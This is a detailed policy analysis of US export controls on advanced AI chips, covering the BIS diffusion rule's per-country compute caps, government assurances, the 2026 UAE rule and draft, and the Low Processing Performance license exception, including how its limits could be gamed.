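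The announcement made it unclear whether the exceptions still existed. In June 2025 Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association said some companies had heard they could keep using them, which he found confusing because BIS planned to rescind the rule (Export Compliance Daily, *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say*, 2025).

The answer made little difference to a German buyer, who could now get chips without using the AIA exception. It mattered more to a server factory in Vietnam, where chips had needed a license since 2023 and the ACM exception could still remove that requirement. After BIS (2026) confirmed that sales to companies headquartered in Tier 3 countries still needed licenses, Crowell & Moring advised exporters to apply for licenses unless a permitted exception was available.

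## The compute cap on each Tier 2 country

BIS planned to approve most license applications for chips going to a Tier 2 country until the chips it had licensed there reached 790 million TPP, and then to refuse the rest. Every Tier 2 country had the same limit, which covered the three years from 2025 through 2027.

### The limit in H100s

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) convert the cap into H100s in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They multiply the H100's 1,978.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second by 8 to get a TPP of 15,831. Dividing the cap of 790 million by that figure gives 49,901 chips.

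BIS probably chose a number of chips and converted it to TPP, because 50,000 times a rounded TPP of 15,800 is exactly 790 million. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet released with the rule, also described the cap as 50,000 advanced GPUs per country. CSIS estimates that 50,000 H100s would cost about $1.25 billion.

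The cap appeared in § 742.6(b)(10), which sets out how BIS reviews applications. Below the cap, applications had a presumption of approval, so BIS could still refuse a buyer it considered risky. Above the cap, they faced a "policy of denial", which is harsher wording than the presumption of denial for Tier 3. If the rule is read literally, once Poland had received 50,000 H100s, applications to export more there would have faced a stricter standard than applications to export any to China. BIS may not have intended this, because the rule's preamble refers to a presumption of denial for large quantities in one place and a policy of denial above the cap in another.

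BIS did not say how it would divide a country's allocation among competing buyers. It would presumably have deducted chips from the allocation as it approved each application, and national governments had no say in who got them. Patel and colleagues point out that one cloud company could have taken a country's whole allocation with a single cluster of about 13,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. BIS also did not say whether it would license part of an order that exceeded the remaining allocation or refuse the whole order.

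### One total for three years

The regulation describes the 790 million TPP as a "cumulative installed base", meaning a running total of the chips in place. A country that received 500 million TPP in 2025 would have had 290 million left for 2026 and 2027 together. If it had received all 790 million in 2025, BIS would have refused further licenses for two years.

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in the preamble that chips would stop counting toward a country's cap after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale", which was supposed to allow new chips to replace them. If 1,000 H100s in Poland had failed, for example, Polish companies could have replaced them without using any more of the cap.

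This provision was missing from the legal text of the country cap, although BIS included it in the legal text for validated companies. BIS also had no obvious way to learn that a chip had failed. Validated companies had to report lost and broken chips twice a year, but the rule did not require this of ordinary license holders. Unless BIS had added a reporting condition to each license, BIS's total would probably have kept rising even as chips wore out.

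The preamble was also unclear about resale. Its wording would remove chips from Poland's total if a Polish company sold its servers to another company in Warsaw, even though the chips would still be running in Poland. BIS presumably meant sales to buyers abroad. A sale from Poland to Brazil would generally have needed its own license and then counted toward Brazil's cap.

BIS set no figure for 2028 or later, citing changes in security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry. It promised to review future allocations every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. According to the preamble, the licensing policies would continue unless BIS changed them, but their only cap ended in 2027. A company planning to open a data center in a Tier 2 country in 2028 could not have known whether that country would get a new allocation, keep the rest of the old one, or get nothing.

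### How BIS planned to keep count

An exporter had to calculate the total TPP of its order and enter it on the license application. A server with eight H100s has a TPP of about 126,600, so an order for 1,000 of these servers would have used 16 percent of a country's cap. A company supplying data centers in several capped countries needed a separate application for each one.

Each application also had to include a purchase order or equivalent contract for the actual quantity of chips. The contract could depend on BIS granting the license, so the buyer did not have to commit its money first. BIS would generally license no more than the quantity in the contract. This made it harder for a company to reserve a large part of a country's cap for customers it had not yet found.

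Licenses for these chips would generally last one year instead of the usual four, though exporters could ask for longer. The shorter period discouraged companies from holding unused licenses, but BIS did not say that an expired license would return its TPP to the country. Under the regulation, BIS counted licensed chips whether or not they were shipped. An Indian company that canceled an order after BIS approved it might therefore have reduced India's allocation without receiving any chips.

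BIS estimated that the whole rule, including the new exceptions, would add only 800 submissions to its workload.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a public "Country Allocation Dashboard" on its website so buyers could see how much of each cap remained. The dashboard listed each country's allocation and the total processing performance (TPP) licensed so far. BIS had promised timely updates, but the page still showed a last update of 15 January 2025, two days after the rule took effect. Current figures would have helped companies plan, but might also have set off a rush of applications whenever a country approached its limit.

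### What did not count

The cap covered only part of the computing power that a country could obtain. BIS left out:

- chips exported before 2025;
- chips that arrived under a license exception, such as small orders, gaming cards and servers passing through a factory;
- chips for validated end users, which had separate limits; and
- the weaker chips of entry 3A090.b, which the worldwide license requirement did not cover.

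The name "installed base" was misleading because the chips a country already had did not count toward the cap. A country with 30,000 H100s at the end of 2024 could have received licenses for nearly 50,000 more, the same allowance as a country with none. The cap therefore favored countries whose companies had bought early, including some countries that had never needed a license.

BIS used a hypothetical company, ABC, to explain how validation would affect the count. Before ABC was validated, every chip it received under a license would count toward the host country's total. Once it became a validated end user, it would no longer need licenses, and its new chips would count toward its own limit. BIS did not say whether the chips ABC already had would stay in the country's total.

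This mattered to companies waiting for a decision on validation. Patel and colleagues observe that a company could have kept buying chips while it waited, used up a large part of the national cap, and then had its application rejected. Its competitors would also have had fewer chips left to buy.

### Gaps between the preamble and the legal text

The legal text in the eCFR says that BIS would count the chips licensed to a country "cumulatively beginning in 2025", so the count would not restart each year. One part of the preamble also describes a single total. Another part says that BIS would add up the chips licensed "in a given calendar year", which taken alone suggests a yearly quota that would have allowed about 150,000 H100s over three years. The yearly wording was almost certainly a drafting mistake.

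BIS also gave inconsistent starting dates. In the preamble, it said counting would begin when the rule took effect, on 13 January 2025, but its website gave the date as 1 January. The legal text gave only the year, 2025. The twelve-day difference probably mattered little, but BIS was also inconsistent about which chips it would count, which was more serious. The preamble referred to chips exported after the starting date, while the legal text referred to chips licensed from 2025 onward.

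If BIS had licensed 10,000 H100s for the United Arab Emirates in late 2024 and the exporter had shipped them in March 2025, the chips would have counted toward the country's cap under the rule's preamble but not under its legal text. The two versions also differ for 10,000 H100s bought by a Polish company that March, because exports to Poland did not need a license until the rule's compliance date in May. Patel and colleagues assume that such shipments would count, but they could not tell how BIS would learn about them.

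The two paragraphs of § 742.6 that conflicted over an Indian company's site in Germany also conflicted over a site in a Tier 2 country that belonged to a Tier 1 company without validation. One paragraph gave companies headquartered in Tier 1 a presumption of approval with no limit on quantity, while the next applied the cap to any shipment to a Tier 2 country. If a French company without validation had applied to send 5,000 H100s to its own site in Brazil after Brazil reached its cap, BIS could have used the first paragraph to approve the application or the second to refuse it.

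The preamble suggests the French company is exempt from the cap, because it applies the cap only to buyers headquartered outside Tier 1. The White House fact sheet applies it to companies without validation that are "located outside of close allies", which would cover the company's site in Brazil.

BIS said on its website that any chips approved under a license would count toward the host country's total. If that statement and the preamble were both correct, the French company could have used up Brazil's allocation and then continued to receive chips after BIS began refusing Brazilian companies. The rule's drafters may have expected most large Tier 1 companies to seek validation, which would have made such cases rare.

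### The cap in newer chips

BIS set the cap in TPP, so the cap allowed fewer chips with each faster generation. The table applies the TPP formula to Nvidia's published figures for dense matrices. A chip's highest TPP at any bit length counts toward the cap. Nvidia describes its specifications for Rubin, the generation it introduced in 2026, as preliminary.

| Chip | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits | Chips within the cap |
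|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 15,800 | Not supported | 49,900 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 21,900 |
| B300 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 | 14,600 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 13,200 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 5,600 |

The GB300 uses the same processor as the B300 but runs it faster, in a liquid-cooled rack. One check on the B200's TPP comes from IFP, a Washington think tank, which calculates that 75,000 B200s have about 1.7 times the processing performance of 100,000 H200s. That implies a TPP of nearly 36,000 for each B200.

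Low-precision arithmetic accounts for part of the newer chips' higher TPP. A 4-bit number takes up less space than a 16-bit one and needs simpler circuits, so a chip can process more of them each second. The B200, however, has the same TPP of 36,000 at 16, 8 and 4 bits, because its speed doubles each time the bit length halves, from 2,250 trillion operations per second to 4,500 trillion and then 9,000 trillion.

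Nvidia raised the B300's 4-bit speed to about 13,500 trillion operations per second but not its 8-bit or 16-bit speed. The chip's TPP is therefore 54,000, and each one would have used 50 percent more of a country's cap than a B200. The extra speed would have helped buyers running finished models at 4 bits, but buyers training models at 8 or 16 bits would have used more of the cap for no more computing power.

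The same effect is stronger with Rubin at 16 bits. A country that filled its cap with H100s would have had about 49 quintillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with about 23 quintillion if it had bought Rubins. At 8 bits, the totals would have been equal. Developers can train large models partly in 8-bit arithmetic, so the loss would have depended on how much of their work still needed 16 bits.

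It is also not entirely clear how to calculate Rubin's TPP. Nvidia lists 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for training and 50,000 trillion for running finished models. The higher figure depends on hardware that compresses data during the calculation. The technical notes to entry 3A090 require the manufacturer's highest claimed speed but exclude gains from sparsity. If BIS had accepted the higher figure as dense, Rubin's TPP would have been 200,000 and the cap would have allowed only 3,950 Rubin chips.

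### Checking the 2027 estimate

In February 2025, CSIS estimated that the cap would equal 6,373 of the chips available in 2027. It began with 50,000 H100s, which it converted into 21,988 B200s and then 13,193 GB300s. These numbers are slightly high because the exact starting figure is 49,901. CSIS then assumed chip performance would double every 1.9 years, a rate measured by the research group Epoch AI.

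CSIS's estimate implies a TPP of about 124,000 for a 2027 chip. Nvidia's Rubin exceeded that a year early, so the cap would have allowed about 11 percent fewer Rubins than the number of 2027 chips CSIS expected. Most of the difference comes from Rubin's performance at low precision, since its TPP at 16 bits is only 64,000. CSIS had warned that Nvidia's improvements might be larger or come sooner than it assumed.

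The gap may widen with Rubin Ultra, a larger version of Rubin that Nvidia's March 2025 roadmap scheduled for 2027 with twice the 4-bit performance. If its TPP were also twice Rubin's, the cap would cover about 2,800 of them, less than half the CSIS estimate.

The cap shrank less than these falling chip counts suggest. A cluster of 5,600 Rubins can do as much 8-bit arithmetic as 49,900 H100s, so a country did not lose computing power at that precision by waiting for newer chips. But it fell further behind developers elsewhere, whose clusters kept growing. BIS expected this growth and raised the limit for each nationally validated company eightfold over the three years, but it kept the country cap flat.

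About a year later, the US government allowed much larger sales to China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule on chip sales would let China buy computing power equal to nearly 900,000 H200s. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so this is about 18 times the cap on a Tier 2 country. These sales would still need licenses, and China's actual purchases began far below this ceiling.

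### The same cap for India and Malta

India and Malta both had a cap of 790 million TPP, although India has about 2,500 times as many people. The table divides the cap by approximate population for India, Malta and Poland.

| Country | Population | TPP per person | People per H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.45 billion | 0.5 | 29,000 |
| Poland | 37 million | 21 | 740 |
| Malta | 570,000 | 1,400 | 11 |

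A uniform cap made sense if BIS mainly wanted to keep every country below a certain level of training capacity. A cluster that can train a dangerous model is equally dangerous in Malta and India, so population may be the wrong basis for the cap.

The cap was also poorly suited to limiting Tier 2 countries to models "short of the frontier", which BIS said it would let them develop. A single building with 50,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak could perform 10^26 operations in about two months, enough to reach the threshold for BIS's control on model weights. To prevent this, BIS would have had to set license conditions or refuse to give a single buyer that much of the cap.

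BIS also intended its "uniform default" allocations to limit diversion and encourage companies to seek validation, which involved strict security requirements but offered access to many more chips. A crude default can be acceptable if the companies it constrains have a realistic alternative. The cap would have put little pressure on Malta's companies to seek validation, since they would probably never have needed 50,000 H100s. The pressure would have been strong in India, where the conglomerate Reliance was planning an enormous data center.

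How much of a country's cap was left for smaller buyers would have depended on which companies obtained validation. If Reliance had obtained it, its future purchases would not have counted against India's cap, leaving the cap to smaller Indian buyers. If Reliance had first used up the cap under ordinary licenses, a university or start-up might have had to seek validation despite being much less able to afford the required security measures. The exception for small orders would have reduced this problem by letting each buyer receive about 1,700 H100s a year outside the cap.

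A single figure was also easier to administer. BIS would otherwise have had to set a separate limit for each of about 150 countries and explain why, for instance, Brazil's was higher than Mexico's. Any formula based on population, economic output or planned data centers would have invited lobbying. BIS could still make one adjustment, doubling the cap for a government that gave it security assurances.

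The White House said the allocation would make US technology available to foreign governments, health care providers and other local businesses, a purpose that is harder to reconcile with a uniform cap. India has far more of these users than Malta, so an allocation meant to serve them should have been larger for India. The Biden administration was using the same cap to limit dangerous clusters and to meet ordinary demand, and only the first aim is a reason to treat the two countries alike.

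Setting caps country by country also produced odd results. The seventeen EU members in Tier 2 have about 130 million people, and their separate caps added up to almost 850,000 H100s. India has more than ten times as many people, but its cap was 50,000. A cloud company could have placed 40,000 H100s in each of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania within their caps, but it could not have put all 120,000 in India without validation. If a network had connected the three Baltic sites, the company might have been able to use them together for some training.

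Critics objected that the rule treated countries alike even though the United States trusts them to very different degrees. CSIS noted that India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were in the same tier as Yemen. Tier 2 contained every country that was on neither of the other two lists. Patel and colleagues therefore read too much into the grouping when they saw Singapore's place beside Yemen as a sign of how seriously Washington took smuggling through Singapore.

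Yemen and Switzerland had the same cap, but BIS could still treat them differently because reviewers could reject a suspicious buyer in either country. Yemen's allocation was far larger than its companies were likely to need, so the cap would have done almost nothing to prevent diversion there. BIS would have had to catch smugglers by examining their applications, as it already did for countries where exports required a license before 2025.

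## How government assurances could raise a country's cap

A Tier 2 government could raise its country's cap from 790 million TPP to up to 1.58 billion by giving the US government assurances about security. The higher figure equals about 99,800 H100s or 26,300 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. BIS does not appear to have granted an increase to any country. The Trump administration has since made separate deals that trade much larger quantities of chips for promises from foreign governments.

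### From assurance to higher cap

Under the process that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) outlined in the diffusion rule's preamble, the State and Commerce Departments would lead talks with the foreign government. If the US government found the assurances appropriate, BIS would add the country to paragraph (b) of supplement no. 5 to part 740, directly below the list of eighteen allies in paragraph (a). BIS would then apply its ordinary license policy with the higher cap.

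A company could also prompt the talks. If an exporter wanted to sell more chips than a country's cap allowed, BIS asked it to say so in its license application and to give contact details for the foreign officials who could discuss assurances. Exporters would have had limited reason to do this, because the extra allocation would have belonged to the whole country and a competitor could have used it first.

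A country in paragraph (b) did not become a Tier 1 ally. Polish companies, for example, would still have needed licenses for large orders, because the exception for allied buyers applied only to paragraph (a). The increase was small compared with what a single company could get through validation. A nationally validated company could have had 1.58 billion TPP installed in one country by the end of 2025, as much as the doubled cap allowed a whole country through 2027.

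BIS could raise a country's cap by any amount up to 100 percent, but paragraph (b) had no place to record the amount, so buyers would have had to look for it on BIS's website. The text was unclear about whether foreign companies could use a raised cap. Suppose BIS had doubled Poland's cap, and an Indian company applied to send chips to its own site in Warsaw after Poland had passed 790 million TPP. One paragraph would have let BIS approve the application under Poland's higher cap, but another would have required BIS to refuse it because India had given no assurances.

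### The empty list

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published paragraph (b) in January 2025 with a heading but no countries. The paragraph still listed none in July 2025, according to a copy on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade regulations (*Supplement No. 5 to Part 740*, 2025). BIS's own copy from December 2025 also lists none and cites only the original rule, which suggests that BIS had never amended the supplement.

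BIS had only four months to grant any country a higher cap before it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. After that, a government had nothing to gain from a higher cap, although the eCFR still contained the provision in June 2026.

### What an assurance had to contain

BIS described an assurance only as a commitment to protect advanced chips "consistent with U.S. national security interests". It did not specify whether the commitment would be a treaty or a letter, whether the text would be public, or whether US officials could inspect data centers. It also did not set a deadline for answering a government's offer or explain which promises would earn the full 100 percent increase.

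BIS also did not explain what would happen if a government broke its promise. BIS could presumably have removed the country from paragraph (b), but that would not have recovered chips already exported. If the country had already received chips totaling 1.2 billion TPP, BIS could only have refused to license more.

The White House gave a broader description in its fact sheet, saying that governments could double their caps by signing arrangements that aligned their export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States. The regulation's provision on assurances does not mention clean energy, which has no obvious connection to chip smuggling. The administration may have hoped to use the extra chips to win concessions on other matters.

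Some vagueness was reasonable because countries presented different risks. The United States might have wanted better customs checks from Malaysia and limits on Chinese investment from the United Arab Emirates. But governments had almost no guidance for preparing an offer, and the best available model was an agreement between two companies.

### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. US officials had worried about G42's links to China, including its use of Huawei equipment. The companies therefore signed a binding agreement on security and responsible use of AI, backed by assurances to the US and Emirati governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. G42 also reportedly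 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations.

The agreement did not replace export licenses. In late 2024, BIS reportedly approved exports of advanced chips to a Microsoft-run site in the UAE, on the condition that Microsoft bar certain people from the site, including anyone working for an organization headquartered in China.

These terms show what a government assurance might have included, but a government's promises would have had to be different. Microsoft could control who entered its building and used its servers. To earn a higher cap for the whole country, the UAE would have had to take responsibility for chips belonging to every company there, which would probably have meant licensing reexports, inspecting cargo and prosecuting smugglers. Microsoft also had a strong interest in keeping its American licenses, while a government might have been less willing to police its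 own state-backed company.

Later deals involved more computing power than the 2025 provision could have allowed. In May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation, and Reuters reported that they were discussing up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. Even if all of these had been H100s, each year's supply would have been five times the doubled cap for 2025 through 2027. That November, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. That is 2.1 billion TPP per company, about a third more than the highest cap a country could have had.

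### The March 2026 draft

Early in 2026 the Commerce Department considered making such assurances part of a worldwide system. Alper and Nellis, reporting for Reuters on 5 March 2026, described a draft that set conditions according to the number of chips:

| Size of the purchase or installation | Condition in the draft |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | A license might be needed, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that prevented them from being linked into a cluster |
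| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in US AI data centers, or security guarantees |

According to the draft, the administration had already required assurances from Saudi Arabia before it could buy advanced chips.

The draft gave close allies no general exemption. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would need US permission for virtually all AI chip exports. Under the draft, a German company buying 100,000 chips would have needed its government to negotiate with Washington, although it could have bought them without a license under the diffusion rule.

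The thresholds were far higher than the 2025 caps, though. Tom's Hardware described the lowest tier as up to 1,000 GB300s, with a faster approval process. If the higher tiers used the same chip, 100,000 chips would come to 6 billion TPP, nearly four times the doubled cap, and all of them could have gone to one foreign company.

Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the think tank IFP, told Alper and Nellis that the draft could help the government stop chips from being diverted to China. But he thought its worldwide license requirements were too broad, and that they raised concerns about the administration using them as leverage over allies. The investment condition supports this concern, because a Saudi investment in a Texas data center doesn't help prevent chips in Riyadh from being resold.

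The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing new rules but denied that it was returning to Biden's framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It said it wanted to formalize the approach it had used in its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The denial was fair about the country tiers and fixed caps, but both systems would have required licenses worldwide. People familiar with the draft told Reuters that it seemed quite burdensome too (Freifeld, 2026, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*).

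The department withdrew the draft, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", on 13 March without giving a reason. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected a disagreement among administration officials over how to reconcile American dominance in AI with national security. An administration official said only that the discussions had been preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). BIS did not revive the draft's size tiers in its November 2026 rule.

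### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

BIS instead wrote a rule for one country, the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2026), which took effect on 10 July, moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5, which includes Germany and Japan. Under the policy BIS was then enforcing, this move would normally have ended the license requirement for advanced chips. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE but exempted shipments if the final recipient and every end user were on an approved list, the new supplement no. 8 to part 740. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), a law firm's analysis, corrects press reports that the rule had made advanced chips license-free for the whole country.

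Three groups are on the list:

- Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42, including its cloud subsidiary, and Core42, another G42 company.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The rule sets no limit on how many chips these recipients may receive. The government agencies and the American companies can also use Strategic Trade Authorization, the exception for many other sensitive goods, but G42 and Core42 are approved only for chips and related items.

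The approval of G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The same expiry provision appears in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026), a copy of the regulation from August. BIS wrote in the preamble that the two must "become U.S. companies" by that date or apply to keep their status. It did not define the phrase, so it is unclear whether moving their headquarters would be enough or whether ownership would also have to change. The regulation itself does not include this requirement, so under its literal wording the approval would lapse even if both companies had become American, unless BIS gave notice first.

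Other companies in the UAE can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not give the Defense and Energy Departments a role in this decision, although both were to help review the country caps under the diffusion rule. BIS also said it intended to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm that is not on the list.

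The sentence about MGX drew the most criticism. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), the firm had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its possible national security risks.

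BIS justified the rule by pointing to the UAE's export controls, its military cooperation with the United States and its investment there, which BIS valued at more than $1 trillion. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE. But the supplement does not require approved companies to report their chip inventories or meet a security standard for data centers. The unpublished terms of other agreements may include such conditions. The EAR's controls on particular uses and users also still apply after approval. Morrison Foerster describes the November 2026 restriction on renting computing power to Chinese companies as an end-use control, so a supplier should still need a license to send chips to G42 for a data center that will serve such customers on a large scale.

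### A common ceiling or separate bargains

The 2025 provision would also have required separate negotiations with each government, since BIS had not written a standard assurance for governments to sign. The maximum cap would have been the same for every country, so the UAE's could not have risen above 1.58 billion TPP, however much it promised or invested. The July 2026 rule has no such ceiling, and BIS has offered the rule's terms only to the UAE.

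The low ceiling weakened the United States' bargaining position with the governments that wanted the most chips. A country planning a campus with hundreds of thousands of chips had little reason to change its export controls in return for another 50,000 H100s. Separate deals let the United States offer much more and ask for more in return. They are less useful to a country such as Malta, which cannot offer a trillion dollars of investment and may struggle to get a meeting. With a published ceiling, Malta would at least have known how much it could gain.

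Any Emirati university or start-up could have applied for chips under a higher national cap. The July rule exempts G42 and the American cloud companies from needing a license, but universities and start-ups that are not on the approved list still need one.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that countries that tolerate evasion of its new rule on rented computing could face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status under US export controls.

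## Small orders that needed no license

A university in a Tier 2 country could buy a few hundred chips without a license, and they did not count toward the country's cap. Under License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP), § 740.29 of the EAR, each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s. BIS set no limit on how many buyers in a country could use the exception.

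The license exception for small orders, called Low Processing Performance (LPP), applied to every destination outside Tier 3, as long as neither the buyer nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in Tier 3. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the exception by saying that the quantities it allowed were well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models.

### One purchase by a Brazilian university

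Suppose a private university in São Paulo had ordered 30 servers from an American manufacturer. With eight H100s in each server, the order comes to 240 chips and 3.8 million TPP, about 14 percent of the university's yearly limit. Under the text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), the sale would have gone as follows:

1. The manufacturer obtains a signed certificate from the university. In it, the university acknowledges that the servers are coming under LPP and agrees not to pass them to any use or user that part 744 of the EAR prohibits. It also certifies that it has not already received 26.9 million TPP under LPP that calendar year.
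2. The manufacturer emails BIS before shipping, because the shipment reaches 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s.
3. The manufacturer ships the servers and sends BIS a copy of the certificate within 30 days.
4. If the university later uses up its limit for the year, it emails BIS as soon as the last shipment arrives.

The manufacturer never had to wait for a reply from BIS. The regulation did not specify how far in advance to send the email in step 2, so the manufacturer could have sent the email and the servers on the same day. The 3.2 million threshold applied to each shipment rather than to the whole order, so two shipments of 15 servers would have needed no advance notice.

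The certificate had to describe the goods in general terms and give their control-list entries, but it did not have to state the number of chips or their TPP. BIS could have found the quantity in US export declarations. Exporters had to enter a new code for LPP on these declarations, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025), a notice to companies that file them. But a server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to São Paulo would not have needed a US declaration.

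The regulation also required a weaker certificate than the rule's preamble described. According to the preamble, the buyer had to confirm that the new order would not take it over the annual limit. Under the regulation's wording, the buyer had to confirm only that the chips it had already received were within the limit. A university that had received 1,500 H100s could therefore have signed truthfully and ordered 1,500 more. The second shipment would have broken the limit, but the manufacturer would not have learned this from the certificate.

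Step 4 had a smaller flaw. A buyer had to notify BIS on receiving the "maximum allowable" 26.9 million TPP, but 1,699 H100s come to slightly less than that and 1,700 to slightly more. Read literally, the rule let a buyer of H100s use its whole allowance without sending the notice.

### Who counted as one buyer

The limit applied to each "ultimate consignee", which the regulation defined as "the ultimate parent entity that has ultimate ownership" of the chips. Under that definition, a Brazilian conglomerate with ten subsidiaries would have had one limit of about 1,700 H100s for the whole group, wherever it put them. The preamble, however, described the ultimate consignee as the entity that owned the chips. On that reading, each subsidiary could have bought its own 1,700, for a total of 17,000, and the group could have raised that total by registering new companies.

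The regulation's definition was the one that bound companies, and it was better for preventing evasion, but it was harder to apply to public bodies. If BIS had treated the Brazilian government as the ultimate parent of the country's federal universities, they would all have had to share one limit. The notice on export declarations gave a third version, describing the limit as "per end user", although a chip's user is often not its owner.

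Counting chips by owner would have restricted companies that own chips and let others run them, so BIS let owners headquartered in Tier 1 count the chips toward the operator's limit instead. A Japanese leasing company could have supplied 1,000 H100s each to hospitals in Brazil, Chile and Kenya, even though the 3,000 chips exceeded its own limit, but a leasing company from Singapore, in Tier 2, could not. This left a gap in the paperwork, because the owner signed the certificate while only the operator would know how many chips it had received from other suppliers.

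The rule was also unclear about which chips counted toward the annual limit. The restriction itself covered only chips received under LPP, so a company with a license for 10,000 H100s could apparently have bought another 1,699 without a license. But the section's definition of "cumulative TPP" covered everything a buyer received in a year and did not mention LPP.

### Distributors and transfers within a country

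LPP covered exports and reexports directly to the buyer. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security excluded sales through distributors, although goods could pass through intermediaries such as freight companies. A reseller in São Paulo, for example, could not have used LPP to import 500 H100s and sell them from stock to local universities.

The exception also did not cover transfers within a country. The university would have needed a license to give ten old servers to another university in Rio de Janeiro, even though an American manufacturer could have sent that second university ten new servers without a license.

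These restrictions were meant to address two risks: chips become harder for BIS to track each time they change hands, and a distributor may sell them to people the controls are meant to exclude. But small institutions often buy their computers from local resellers, so the restrictions would have been most inconvenient for the buyers LPP was supposed to help.

### The Gulf and Central Asia

Before the diffusion rule, buyers in the United Arab Emirates or Kazakhstan needed a license for even one H100. Both CSIS and Patel et al. point out that the LPP exception loosened the controls for countries like these. BIS evidently intended this but may not have achieved it.

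The EAR's general restrictions on license exceptions, in § 740.2, allow only listed exceptions for advanced chips going to Country Groups D:1 and D:4, unless the destination is also in A:5 or A:6. In January 2025, BIS added its other new exceptions, AIA and ACM, to this list but left out LPP. Read literally, the text prevented companies in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan from using LPP.

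This was probably an oversight. LPP's own section excluded only Tier 3, and the notice on export declarations allowed the new code for every country outside that tier. A cautious exporter might still have applied for a license, since a mistake could have meant a penalty.

### What the limit could buy

The table shows how many of each Nvidia chip a buyer could have received in a year, and the smallest shipment that would have required advance notice.

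| Chip | Yearly limit for one buyer | Smallest shipment needing advance notice |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,388 | 642 |
| H100 | 1,699 | 203 |
| B200 | 747 | 89 |
| GB300 | 448 | 54 |
| Rubin | 192 | 23 |

CSIS gives almost the same figures, 742 B200s or 448 GB300s. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so a buyer could have bought six racks a year without a license. The exporter would have had to notify BIS before shipping even one rack.

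BIS was right that one buyer's annual allowance was far too small for frontier training. Running at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, 1,700 H100s would take almost five years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for the rule's control on model weights, and just under six months to perform 10^25. CSIS puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 10^25 operations and reports that OpenAI trained it on roughly 25,000 A100s, whose combined TPP is four to five times the LPP limit.

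Unlike the country cap, the limit restarted every January, so a buyer could have bought 1,699 H100s in December 2025 and as many again a few weeks later. Two years' allowance comes to 53.8 million TPP, slightly more than the total TPP of the 10,000 A100s that the Chinese developer DeepSeek acquired before the export controls, in what Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) calls Asia's first cluster of that size.

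About 29 buyers ordering the maximum in a single year, or ten ordering it in each of the three years, could together have matched a country's entire cap of 790 million TPP. Their chips would normally have been spread across many sites, making them less useful for training a large model, unless the buyers were separate only on paper.

### Splitting an order among several buyers

A smuggler who wanted about 17,000 H100s could have set up ten companies in Malaysia, each with a different local owner, and had each of them order 1,699. Under the rule's definition of a buyer, a company could not have used its own subsidiaries this way, but it could have used front companies whose real ownership it had hidden. Each front company could have truthfully certified that it was within its limit.

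The other safeguards relied on exporters and BIS to detect evasion. Exporters had to check whether a buyer had a Tier 3 parent and whether it planned a prohibited use. BIS could have searched the certificates for new companies that shared an address or had no obvious need for a large computer. A smuggler would also have left signed statements that prosecutors could use later. But BIS would have received many of these certificates only after the chips had left, and the exception did not require buyers to accept inspections or report the chips' location a year later.

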